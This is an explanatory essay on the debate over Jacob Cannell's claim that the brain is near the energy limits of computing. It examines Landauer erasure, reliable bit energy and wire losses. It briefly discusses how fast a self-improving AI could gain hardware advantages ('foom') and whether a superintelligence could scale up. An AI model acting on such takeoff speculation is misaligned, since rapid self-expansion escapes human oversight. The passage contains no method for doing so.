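# The energy and thermodynamic argument in Jacob Cannell's "Brain Efficiency: Much More Than You Wanted to Know"

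## What the post claims and why it was written

In January 2022 Jacob Cannell published *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on how close the human brain comes to the physical limits of computing. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated the risks of advanced AI. Cannell programs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. The press kit of Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs, lists him as chief executive and co-founder. In 2015, as the company recalled in *A Decade Later* (2025), he had argued on the same forum that the brain is one general-purpose learning system rather than a collection of specialised modules.

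The essay covers the brain's efficiency in energy, space, speed, neural circuit design, and the amount of data it needs to learn. Most of the physics concerns energy efficiency, which Cannell measures in operations per joule. He concludes that the brain, given its size, is "probably at or within an OOM or so" of the limit, where an OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten. He also concludes that, regardless of size, it is within "a few" orders of magnitude of a more absolute limit, which a designer could reach only by shrinking the whole device and so shortening its wires. Both limits are for an irreversible computer, which turns the energy of its signals into heat at each step.

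### Bits, heat and the Landauer limit

A physical bit is anything that can rest in one of two states, such as a wire at a high or low voltage. Atoms and electrons at room temperature are in constant random motion, and this thermal noise can knock a bit from one state into the other. The typical energy of the motion is kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy one electron gains across one volt, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or roughly 40 kT. The energy that separates the two states, called the bit energy, must be well above kT for the bit to hold its value.

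In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasing a bit means forcing it into a set state, say 0, whatever it held before. But the laws of physics never merge two states of a system and its surroundings, taken together, into one. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. The least heat this can release is kT ln 2, about 0.018 eV at room temperature, which is called the Landauer limit. The limit also applies to arithmetic that discards bits. When a computer adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum, sixteen bits become about eight, so the computer must release at least eight times the limit, or 0.14 eV.

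Ordinary chips release far more heat. A chip typically sends a 1 by charging a wire and a 0 by draining it, and the energy of the charge becomes heat. Cannell considers the brain an irreversible computer of the same kind. A reversible computer would avoid erasing bits and would recover most of its signal energy for the next step. Thermodynamics does not forbid such a computer, or set a minimum energy for merely moving a bit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space. The drive carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever slows it down can recover the energy that set it moving.

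Cannell accepts reversible computing in principle but objects on practical grounds. He listed the drawbacks in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong thread of April 2023 that invited readers to test his claims. A reversible machine has to avoid erasing bits throughout a calculation. It also lacks the automatic error correction of an ordinary chip, which erases noise at every step, so errors build up and clearing them takes energy. Light can carry signals reversibly, but *Brain Efficiency* puts its wavelength at about a thousand times an electron's, which makes optical parts too bulky for most of the short links inside a chip. Electrical wires can carry signals reversibly only if they superconduct, and known practical superconductors must be kept very cold.

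### The chain of estimates

Cannell builds his minimum from the bottom up, beginning with one bit and ending with the whole brain.

| Step | Estimate in *Brain Efficiency* |
|---|---|
| Bit energy | About 0.1 eV for an unreliable bit, 1 eV for a reliable one |
| Interconnect (axons and dendrites) | One bit energy for each nanometre a bit travels; about 1 watt for the whole brain, or 0.1 watt at low reliability |
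| Synapses | About 100,000 charge carriers for one multiply-add at 8-bit precision; 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain |
| Sum | 0.2 to 2 watts, against the 10 watts Cannell gives the brain |

The energy calculation takes the brain's size as fixed, but the energy a wire uses grows with its length, so a brain with a tenth of the radius would spend a tenth of the energy on its wires. Cannell argues against simply shrinking the brain because a smaller one would have less surface through which to lose heat. This part of the essay is weak. Cannell divides 10 watts by 0.01 square metres to get 1,000 watts per square metre, but a sphere with the 10-centimetre radius he states has a surface of about 0.13 square metres, which gives about 80 watts per square metre. He also calculates the temperature of a body that cools only by radiating, whereas blood cools the brain. A commenter under DaemonicSigil's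 post worked through cooling by contact. Halving the radius halves the power in the wires and quarters the surface, but it also doubles the temperature gradient, so on this model the device gets no hotter. Cannell had not checked the calculation but doubted it, because a given flow of coolant can remove only a limited amount of heat.

### Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude

Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a much larger figure a month before the essay appeared. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient than ...". That is 5.7 orders of magnitude, which Cannell rounds to six.

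Yudkowsky mentions the figure in passing in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which attacks forecasts that use the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He wanted to show that a skilled designer could build an equal mind with less computing power. His first reason was that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one far more easily than the reverse. His second reason was that evolution rarely perfects anything. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger, and after each spike they have to pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of axon and dendrite. Yudkowsky gives no calculation that derives the half-million figure from this pumping.

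He returned to the point in the prize thread. A single spike crossing a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, and the cell must irreversibly pump or take all of them back up. He could not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of maximum efficiency. Cannell answered that besides passing on one bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it, and that this work needs many charge carriers.

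The physicist David Wolpert shared Yudkowsky's intuition. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he expected the machinery that sends a bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limits, though he thought some biological processes, such as making proteins, were very efficient.

Cannell took up the figure in April 2023 in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he wrote that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth". He made the case more carefully a few days later in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 600,000 eV. A machine a million times more efficient would use 0.6 eV per operation. Cannell rounds this to 1 eV and considers it too little for a reliable irreversible machine to do a synapse's work. But 0.6 eV is about 35 times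 the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, so that limit alone would allow the millionfold saving for any operation that erased no more than 35 bits.

So the two figures may describe different limits. Cannell argued that Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that someone could build a conventional machine as small and fast as the brain but a million times more energy-efficient. If he meant the limit for ideal reversible computers, then he agreed with Cannell, and the figure gave his argument little support. Cannell thought the first reading more likely, because a complaint about ion pumping makes little sense if the brain is being compared to a machine that dissipates nothing in its wires. Yudkowsky's wording, "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", fits the second reading better. On that reading, his number could be roughly right but still be poor evidence that biology is wasteful, since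 ordinary chips also fall far short of that limit.

### The dispute over the word "thermodynamic"

DaemonicSigil's post began as a reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, and its most general complaint was that Cannell's limit should not be called thermodynamic. Thermodynamics has survived every revolution in physics, so a limit based on it sounds almost as certain as a mathematical proof and would bind any future inventor, human or machine. Cannell's limit is weaker because it rests on judgements that optical links are too big and superconductors impractical. A future inventor might overcome either obstacle, or find a third way to move bits without loss. DaemonicSigil argued that even if the brain turned out to be the best computer anyone could build, the reason would be that engineering limits are much tighter than thermodynamic ones.

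Cannell replied that he had only ever meant conventional, irreversible computers, "the kind that humans know how to build now". *Brain Efficiency* does limit its scope to "non-exotic, irreversible computers" in its opening pages, and Cannell had already written of the limits for "practical irreversible computers" in a 2021 comment on Yudkowsky's essay. But he omits the restriction in the concluding sentence of his section on energy, where he refers to "fundamental thermodynamic/energy efficiency limits". When another commenter said that the short version was misleading because it sounded much stronger than the long one, Cannell called the criticism fair and agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

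The concession settles only the wording. The organiser of the prize thread was not convinced when DaemonicSigil fell back on exotic reversible machines, since the essay had clearly excluded them. Cannell and DaemonicSigil also continued to disagree about the minimum energy that reliable erasure requires, even in principle.

### What was meant to follow for AI

*Brain Efficiency* gives its motive at the start. Suppose the brain fell six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits. Chips could then improve a millionfold after AI had matched the brain, which Cannell put at perhaps two decades of progress, and AI systems that designed their own hardware might compress those decades into a far shorter time. LessWrong's writers call such a jump a hard takeoff, or "foom". If the brain is already near the limits, matching it uses up most of the room for improvement, and takeoff is slower. (The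 two decades assume that efficiency doubles every year. In 2023 Cannell compared the same millionfold gap to one that had taken the chip industry 40 years to cross.)

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubted some of the physics but thought it hardly mattered. He wrote in the prize thread that if an AI server used 1,000 times the power of a human brain for comparable performance, its electricity would still cost well below his local minimum wage. His claim holds at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, since 1,000 times the brain's 10 to 20 watts is 10 to 20 kilowatts, which would cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the related point under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power station could supply 100 million machines as efficient as the brain, or 100,000 that needed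 1,000 times as much power.

Cannell replied to Byrnes that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough to support only 250 million such AIs at 20 kilowatts each. That limit would do little to slow a takeoff, because 250 million tireless workers of human ability would transform any economy. He also granted that the supply of GPUs was "by far the current bottleneck", and in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he made that supply his main argument about hardware. He argued that Nvidia, the leading maker, was producing only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year, that new designs took months or years, and that an AI that improved itself within days would have to use existing chips. This is a serious argument against a takeoff in days, but it would be just as strong if the brain used a million times more energy than it needed to.

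Another participant in the prize thread accepted nearly all of Cannell's physical premises but called them "not-at-all sufficient" for his conclusions about takeoff. Cannell replied that nobody could prove or disprove foom, and that his aim was to weaken Yudkowsky's case for it. He argued that an efficient brain counts against the idea that evolution is a poor engineer. It also makes molecular nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to master, a less likely source of vastly better computers. Cannell inferred that the brain's learning methods are probably good as well, since the same evolutionary process shaped them. He compared himself to a physicist who calculates that the next bomb test will not set fire to the atmosphere, without needing to show that no future device ever could.

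On this narrower reading, energy limits rule out one route to sudden superiority, a quick millionfold gain from better conventional chips. They leave open the use of more chips, unconventional chips and better software. Cannell described his argument about software as "softer and less quantitative". The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has kept falling quickly since he wrote the post. Better software and cheaper chips can both lower that cost without changing the minimum energy a bit requires.

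## The energy needed for a reliable bit

Cannell uses 1 eV as the energy needed for a reliable bit, about 55 times the Landauer limit. The later steps of his argument depend on this figure. If 0.018 eV were enough, his minimum energy for the brain's wiring would fall 55-fold.

### From the Landauer limit to 1 eV

The extra energy protects the bit against noise. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, modelled a switch as one electron and two wells with a barrier of height E between them. The electron's position is the bit. Thermal motion occasionally carries the electron over the barrier, with probability

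p = exp(−E/kT)

At room temperature, every extra 0.06 eV of barrier therefore makes errors ten times rarer. Setting the error probability p to one half gives E = kT ln 2, which equals the Landauer limit, but a switch with a barrier that low would be useless because the electron's position would carry no information. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that a practical barrier must be much higher, and that an irreversible switch turns the energy used to cross or lower the barrier into heat.

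In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005), Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing, doubted that the energy of a practical bit would ever fall much below 1 eV, or about 40 kT. At that energy the error rate p is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and with a higher rate large computations would go wrong too often. He argued that error-correcting codes do not lower the energy needed, because a bit spread over several redundant copies needs at least as much energy in total for the same reliability. Cooling the chip does not help either. It lowers kT inside the machine, but the refrigerator then uses the energy saved to pump the heat out into a warm room.

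Cannell cites both papers, along with Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) and a 2012 paper by Cavin, Paolo Lugli and Zhirnov. He summarised the 2012 paper as deriving a minimum of around 1 eV. A commenter under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* looked up the figures and found 0.5 eV for interconnect and 1.7 eV for memory, on either side of Cannell's number. The National Academies' *Appendix D Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* gives a lower minimum of 2 to 4 kT, or 0.05 to 0.1 eV, for a single switching event. By the formula above, even a barrier of 4 kT fails about 2% of the time, which is too often for a large reliable machine.

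*Brain Efficiency* lists three energies per bit, each with an error rate. The table shows a check of these figures at 300 kelvin. The third error rate comes from one of Cannell's footnotes.

| Bit energy | Cannell's error rate | Error rate from the formula | Energy that would give Cannell's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.018 eV |
| 0.1 eV | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 eV |
| 1 eV | 10⁻²⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5 eV |

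Judging by the last column, Cannell probably started from the error rates, calculated the energies and rounded each to one significant figure. Rounding 0.018 to 0.02 has little effect on the error rate, but rounding 1.5 down to 1 changes it by a factor of more than 100 million, because the error rate depends exponentially on the energy.

Cannell relies on the 10⁻²⁵ error probability when he says that a GPU made of ideal single-electron transistors, running at 1 volt, would make about two logic errors a month. His footnote multiplies 10¹⁰ transistors by 10⁹ cycles a second by 10⁶ seconds, which gives 10²⁵ chances of an error in about twelve days. At the rate the formula gives for 1 eV, the same chip would make about 160 errors a second, or about 400 million a month. Raising the bit energy to 1.5 eV restores the two errors a month, so the mistake makes Cannell's minimum a third too low but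 doesn't change its order of magnitude.

### Whether erasing a bit must use up its energy

DaemonicSigil accepted that a bit needs a barrier of about 1 eV but denied that erasing the bit has to dissipate that much energy. Frank had drawn the same distinction in the paper Cannell cites. Frank's 1 eV is the energy of the signal, which an ordinary chip loses when it discharges the wire. A better circuit could return most of it to the power supply, as a hybrid car recovers energy when it brakes. Frank also made this distinction in his slides for *The Reversible Computing Question* (2006), where he warned that "involved" does not necessarily mean "dissipated".

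Cannell held that the Landauer limit applies only to an erasure that takes infinite time or succeeds half the time. He is right about time. The half comes from setting p to one half in the barrier formula, and there p is the chance that a stored bit flips by accident, which is different from the chance that an erasure fails. For failed erasures the relation runs the other way. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a procedure sets it to 0 with error rate ε. The drop in the bit's entropy fixes the least average heat at

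kT [ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)]

When the error probability ε is one half, the procedure achieves nothing and the minimum energy is zero. At ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the minimum equals kT ln 2 to thirteen decimal places. Near-perfect erasure therefore requires at least kT ln 2, with no additional thermodynamic minimum for reliability.

In a follow-up post in spring 2023, DaemonicSigil simulated a procedure to see whether that minimum can be reached. The obvious way to clear a bit is to leave the barrier up and raise the energy of the "1" well until the electron spills over into the "0" well. If the bit was a 1, the electron has to climb nearly the whole barrier, and all that energy becomes heat when the electron falls down the other side. If the bit was a 0, nothing happens. This method used about 20 kT of energy on average.

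The cheaper procedure has three steps:

1. Lower the barrier. The electron can now hop freely between the two wells, and the old value is gone.
2. Raise the "1" well slowly. The electron keeps hopping, and as the well rises it spends less and less of its time there.
3. Put the barrier back once the electron is almost certainly in the "0" well.

Raising a well takes work only while the electron is in it. If the well rises slowly enough, the chance of finding the electron there at height E is 1/(1 + exp(E/kT)), which falls from one half at the start to under 1% at E = 5 kT. The total work approaches but never exceeds kT ln 2, however high the well goes. Raising it to about 35 kT reduces the error rate to 10⁻¹⁵, and the last 30 kT of the climb take almost no work because the well is almost always empty. DaemonicSigil's simulation began with the bit held securely behind a high barrier, and erasing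 it with that error rate took 0.81 kT, compared with the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT.

Cannell told DaemonicSigil that reliable erasure for far less than 40 kT would be a "publish-worthy result", and he gave several reasons for doubting this one. He first objected that 0.81 kT was an average over many trials, and compared it to clearing many bits with 75% success and then averaging the energy. But the simulation averages only the work, which varies between erasures, and every erasure succeeds with the same near-certainty. The average also determines a computer's power consumption, because the variation averages out in a chip that erases 10¹⁹ bits a second.

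His second, more fundamental objection was that a barrier 40 kT high must itself consist of particles held firmly in place, so moving it reliably should take another 40 kT, and whatever moves the barrier should need a barrier of its own. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit was, so it carries no information and there is no second bit to erase. DaemonicSigil's example was a spinning wheel with electric charges glued around its rim. As the charges pass the electron, they raise and lower its wells, and with good bearings the wheel loses only the energy that the erasure takes. If moving a barrier always created a new bit, Landauer's procedure would lead to the same endless regress.

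Cannell then argued that the wheel could erase only passing signals. He said a real memory has to hold a bit until another signal triggers its erasure, and that steering the electron when that signal arrives would take about 1 eV. DaemonicSigil replied that the signal could move the electron into the wheel's reach by a reversible step. Such a step needs the electron's energy to be 1 eV below that of any unwanted states nearby, but it does not have to dissipate that energy. The two never agreed.

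### The same dispute among engineers

Craig Lent's group at the University of Notre Dame had already disputed this with Zhirnov and Cavin. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic scaling*, noted that if conventional transistors were going to end up near the theoretical minimum, nobody would have reason to look for a different device. They argued that a barrier has to be high while the device holds a bit but can be lowered smoothly before the bit changes, so the energy lost need not equal the barrier's height. The idea came from papers by Landauer, Robert Keyes and Charles Bennett in the 1960s and 1970s.

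Zhirnov and Cavin replied with an argument much like Cannell's second objection. In an electronic switch, electrodes create the barrier, so moving it means charging and discharging them, and Zhirnov and Cavin calculated that even slow charging would lose more than kT ln 2. The Notre Dame group tested this on a real capacitor and reported the results in a reply to Zhirnov and Cavin (Boechler, Whitney and colleagues, 2011). The capacitor stored far more than kT ln 2 but lost far less than kT ln 2 when charged and discharged. The measurement left out losses in the generator that supplied the changing voltage. The group did not consider these losses fundamental, because a resonant circuit could recycle that energy.

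This is good evidence against a minimum energy for moving a barrier, though it concerns one component and not a complete erasing device. In *Fundamental energy limits in the physics of small-scale binary switches*, Gammaitoni, Chiuchiú and colleagues (2014) simulated a single tiny cylinder of nickel-iron alloy used as a magnetic switch and found that the minimum energy needed to flip it depended on the procedure. A universal requirement of 40 kT would not vary in this way. Cannell reads Landauer's 1961 paper as supporting the higher figure, but in *Information is physical* (1991) Landauer summed up his position by writing, "There are no unavoidable energy consumption requirements per step in a computer."

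### What speed costs

Erasing a bit with less energy takes longer. The erasure in DaemonicSigil's simulation took about 1,200 times as long as the electron's typical hop between neighbouring states, partly because the simulation used a crude schedule for moving the wells. DaemonicSigil also pointed to a published result in which the energy needed for erasure is kT ln 2 + c/t, where t is the time allowed and c is a constant that depends on the device. The first term is the minimum energy, which is needed however slowly the bit is erased. The second is the extra energy needed to finish in time t, and it halves whenever t doubles.

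Frank's 2005 paper gives the electrical version. Draining a charge Q through a resistance R at a steady rate over a time t loses Q²R/t of energy, whereas suddenly discharging it from a capacitance C loses Q²/2C. The ratio of the slow loss to the sudden one is 2RC/t, so cutting the loss from 40 kT to 1 kT takes a time of 80 RC, where RC is the circuit's natural response time. A processor that slowed down 80-fold would lose most of its value, but a separate unit could erase the bits. DaemonicSigil suggested sending unwanted bits to a unit with a hundred slow erasers for every fast one, which requires more material instead of more time.

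A machine built to match the brain would need much less extra energy for speed. Cannell puts neurons at about a million times slower than a chip's clock, so electronics running at the brain's pace would have ample time to recover signal energy. But slow circuits leak charge while they wait. Cannell would also say that a circuit that recovers its signal energy is already partly reversible and so falls outside his claim. That defence works, but it makes the 1 eV part of the definition of a conventional computer.

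Cannell had relied heavily on a passage in which Frank said that any reliable irreversible device must lose about 1 eV per operation, "full stop, end of story". Some time after the 2023 exchange, Frank joined the thread and explained that he had meant conventional designs that erase a bit by discarding its signal energy. More complicated procedures, he said, could in theory bring the loss closer to kT ln 2 but would take longer. He added that most analyses of such procedures ignore the energy needed to run the control mechanism, which can be substantial, and that only a detailed study of a specific device would show what is realistic.

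Frank agreed with DaemonicSigil about the physics but gave Cannell's second objection some merit as an engineering point. The 1 eV figure is a sound estimate for machines that discard their signals, as present chips do, but it is not the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

### How far GPUs are from their limits

Cannell applied his bit energy to the GPUs of 2021. Ten billion transistors at a billion cycles a second make 10¹⁹ possible switches a second. At 1 eV each, that is 1.6 watts, or 0.8 watts if half the transistors switch in each cycle, as he assumes. He rounds this to 1 watt and compares it with about 100 watts for a real GPU, a gap of two orders of magnitude. Each transistor also needs wires, which he counts as perhaps ten more minimal elements, and this raises the minimum to about 10 watts and shrinks the gap to one order of magnitude. (His 100 watts works out at 60 to 125 eV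 per switch, rather less than the "few hundred electrons" per transistor that he mentions.)

The estimate depends on the share of transistors that switch. If only a tenth of them switched in each cycle, the minimum would fall fivefold and the gap would widen by the same factor. Cannell expected designers to achieve less than a tenfold improvement in practice. He took from the 2012 paper by Cavin and colleagues that chips at the end of their development would hold 100 times as many transistors but be only about three times as energy-efficient. Such a GPU would have 3 trillion transistors and draw 10 kilowatts with all of them running.

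Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found more room for improvement in CMOS, the standard transistor technology. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates the least energy CMOS would need for one arithmetic operation, including the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires, and the energy lost to current leaking through transistors that are off. The central estimate is a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. This is roughly 1,300 eV per operation, compared with about 270,000 eV for a 2023 chip.

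The two estimates measure different things, which may explain part of the gap between them. Cannell asks how little energy a device could use to perform the same switching as an existing GPU. Ho and colleagues ask how little energy the arithmetic could take, and a better design may need fewer switches for each multiplication. Their question is more useful for forecasting AI hardware. Even so, 200-fold is only a little over two orders of magnitude, which is close to the top of Cannell's range and far below six.

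The 2023 limit is for operations on 4-bit numbers, so it should be compared with a newer chip's 4-bit speed. A chip that draws 1,000 watts would reach the limit at 4.7 × 10¹⁸ of these operations a second. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes many more transistors, so comparing a chip's 16-bit speed with the 4-bit limit would make the remaining room for improvement look much larger than it is. Similarly, chips that switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic perform many more operations per joule without reducing the energy needed for any single bit.

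### The state of reversible chips

All these limits assume that the chip discards its signal energy. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle work entirely by reversible steps. Such a computer's program has to store its intermediate results or run backwards to clear them, and *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* lists decades of later papers on how much extra running time and memory this takes.

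Hardware has progressed more slowly. Cannell described the field as close to "a single lone researcher and some grad students", meaning Frank, whom Quanta Magazine (2025) also featured in an article on reversible computing. Posting as mikepfrank on the forum Hacker News, Frank reported that his group's logic circuits cut energy use by at least four orders of magnitude in simulations that assumed an ideal power supply. A real circuit needs a resonator that delivers energy to the logic and recovers it on every cycle with hardly any loss, and Frank called this the whole challenge. The Notre Dame group left the resonator out of its measurement.

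In another comment, mikepfrank predicted that conventional chips would stop improving within about a decade and that nearly all computing would have to be reversible within two decades. He has a stake in that forecast, and in his reply to the erasure thread he said that much work remained before these ideas could be called practical. Cannell could reasonably leave reversible machines out of a near-term estimate. But an improvement of four orders of magnitude would account for most of the gap that Yudkowsky claimed, and nobody has yet built a power supply efficient enough to achieve it.

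## The energy needed to send a bit along a wire

About half of the minimum energy Cannell calculates for the brain is for moving bits through axons and dendrites. He calculates this half by counting the full bit energy again for every nanometre a bit travels. Physicists objected most sharply to this step.

### The tile model

*Brain Efficiency* treats a wire as a row of tiles, each a minimal computer that receives a bit from the tile behind it and passes it to the tile in front. In an irreversible wire, each transfer overwrites whatever the next tile held and so uses one bit energy. Cannell sets the tile size to an electron's de Broglie wavelength, the distance over which its quantum wave repeats. That is 1.2 nanometres for an electron with 1 eV of energy, which he rounds to 1 nanometre.

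One electronvolt per nanometre is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, which Cannell rounds to 10⁻¹⁹. A millimetre contains a million 1-nanometre tiles, so moving a bit one millimetre takes 10⁻¹³ joules, or 100 femtojoules (fJ). Moving an unreliable 0.1 eV bit the same distance takes 10 fJ, but the machine needs elaborate error correction. Without the rounding, the two figures are 160 and 16 fJ. Cannell keeps the 1-nanometre tile for the weaker bit, although an electron with 0.1 eV has a wavelength of 3.9 nanometres. A tile of that length would reduce the 16 fJ to 4 fJ.

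Cannell called his range "an excellent fit" for the wires in real chips. One paper he cites, by Sunghyun Park and colleagues (2013), reports 40.4 fJ per bit per millimetre. Spxtr, a LessWrong user who works in nanoelectronics, put the cited measurements and simulations at tens to hundreds of femtojoules. Cannell wrote that his simple model had repeatedly given the right order of magnitude before he found the measured values in the literature.

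### One watt for the brain's wiring

To get from a millimetre to a brain, Cannell multiplies by the total length of axons and dendrites and by an average data rate of 10 bits a second. His result of 1 watt implies a length of about 10⁹ metres, or a million kilometres:

10¹⁸ nm × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nm = 1 watt

The length is reconstructed from that total, and *Brain Efficiency* gives no source for it. If 10⁹ metres of wiring completely filled the brain's 1,000 cubic centimetres, the average wire would be 1.1 micrometres thick, which is reasonable for a mixture of axons and dendrites. Wiring ten times as long would have to average less than 0.4 micrometres thick, and would leave no room for anything else. The true length is therefore unlikely to be ten times greater, but this check doesn't rule out a length several times shorter.

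The data rate of 10 bits a second looks too high. Elsewhere in the essay, Cannell says the average neuron fires about once every two seconds, so each spike would have to carry 20 bits. Even if the receiving cell could detect the timing of every spike to the millisecond, a neuron firing at random at this rate could send at most about 6 bits a second, and real neurons will send fewer. This correction alone would lower the 1 watt figure to 0.6 watts or less.

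Cannell also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle for myelinated axons, which have a fatty sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart. The spike jumps from gap to gap, and Merkle put the energy of one jump at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is 5 fJ per millimetre, or 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometre. In a footnote, Cannell presents this as support because it is only about twice the Landauer limit per nanometre. But it is also a twentieth of the 100 fJ he gives as the minimum for reliable signals and half his minimum for unreliable ones, so if Merkle is right, some of the brain's axons already use less energy than Cannell's limit allows.

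### The loss from charging a wire

Charlie Steiner, a physicist, wrote under *Brain Efficiency* that the wire model sounded so unphysical that he had gone looking for it in the references, without success. He gave the standard account instead. A wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, a device that stores charge when there is a voltage across it. Each time a chip charges or drains the wire, the energy lost as heat is

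½CV²

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt. The energy depends on the square of the voltage because a higher voltage puts more charge on the wire and also gives each unit of charge more energy. Steiner estimated the capacitance of a typical chip wire and got about 70 fJ per millimetre at 1 volt, in the middle of Cannell's range. "But look at the scaling", he added.

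Byrnes, who had made the same objection, set out the case at length in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He argued that a wire does not contain a chain of separate bits. Suppose the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, which is fast for a chip. The signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. In Landauer's argument, copying a bit uses energy because two bits that could have differed are forced to agree. The two halves of this wire never differed, so no information is erased.

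Cannell argued for treating a wire as a chain of shorter segments. If the wire is cut in half, he said, the first half must still send a reliable bit to the second, so the pair needs 2 eV. Cutting each half again raises the total to 4 eV, and so on until the segments are the size of an electron's wavelength. He added that thermal noise builds up at each of these steps unless the wire erases it. Byrnes replied that by this reasoning every atom in a memory chip's capacitor would be a separate bit, and storing one bit would take billions of copies. He said he could derive the textbook formulas for electrical noise from basic physics, and those formulas contain no such build-up from one nanometre to the next.

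### Why the two models agree at 1 volt

Cannell took Steiner's number as confirmation. One electron per volt per wavelength works out at a capacitance of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, exactly Steiner's estimate, and Cannell thought the odds of this happening by chance were practically nil. (He also said that using the precise wavelength of 1.23 nanometres changed his own energy figure to 81 fJ, even closer to Steiner's 70. He had divided the rounded 100 fJ by 1.23. The unrounded figure is 130.)

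The match has a simpler explanation. A commenter under Byrnes's post found measured capacitances for Intel's chip wires as low as 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At 1 volt, such a wire carries 0.94 extra electrons per nanometre. The tile model assumes one electron per nanometre, so near 1 volt it gives roughly the right energy. At other voltages the real wire carries more or less charge and the agreement ends:

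| Voltage | Tile model, 1 nm tiles, one electron each | Capacitance, measured Intel wire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 V | 160 fJ per mm | 75 fJ per mm |
| 0.5 V | 80 fJ per mm | 19 fJ per mm |
| 0.1 V | 16 fJ per mm | 0.75 fJ per mm |

At 0.1 volts the models differ by a factor of 21. At that voltage, a millimetre of this wire holds about 94,000 extra electrons, or one for every 11 nanometres. Steiner had told Cannell that the charge spreads along the whole wire and that nothing requires one electron per segment. The signal is still very reliable because its total energy is about 4,700 eV, thousands of times the 1 eV that protects a bit against noise.

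Cannell replied that a wire may use more electrons at a lower voltage but that the energy per tile can't fall below the minimum for a bit. This reply only restates the assumption in dispute. The paper he cites for a value of 40.4 fJ describes "low-swing" signalling, which engineers already use to save wire energy by sending bits with a smaller change of voltage, as the capacitance formula suggests.

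With the measured capacitance and Cannell's own length and data rate for the brain, wires would use 0.19 watts at 0.5 volts and 7.5 milliwatts at 0.1 volts, compared with his 1 watt and 0.1 watts. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that transistors at the brain's 70 millivolts could still switch about a thousand times faster than neurons. However, transistors leak badly at such low voltages. At 0.1 volts, one that is switched off still passes about a fiftieth of its full current, so a real design would probably use a voltage between 0.1 and 0.5 volts.

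### How far wire losses could fall

Byrnes asked how low the voltage could go if only the wire mattered, an approach he credits to Eli Yablonovitch, a physicist at Berkeley. A transistor works by raising and lowering an energy barrier for single electrons. To stop the current reliably, the barrier has to change by about 20 kT, which takes about 500 millivolts for one electron. A wire has no such barrier, so its signal only has to stand out from the thermal noise. That noise is about 0.035 millivolts at chip speeds, and a signal twenty times as large would be 0.7 millivolts.

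Chips run their wires at the voltage their transistors need, because the wire that carries a bit also has to operate the next switch. This makes the wire's voltage about 700 times higher than it needs to be just to carry the bit, and its losses about 500,000 times higher. Byrnes rounds the difference in losses to six orders of magnitude.

That saving would be smaller on shorter wires. Byrnes says in a footnote that each message might need up to 20 kT, or 0.5 eV, whatever the distance. A millimetre of the Intel wire at 500 millivolts uses about 117,000 eV per change, so its energy use could still fall about 230,000-fold before reaching 0.5 eV. On a wire a hundredth of that length, the same minimum would limit the reduction to about 2,300-fold.

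Getting there would take a different kind of switch, or a tiny converter in front of every transistor that steps the voltage up. Byrnes lists several candidates:

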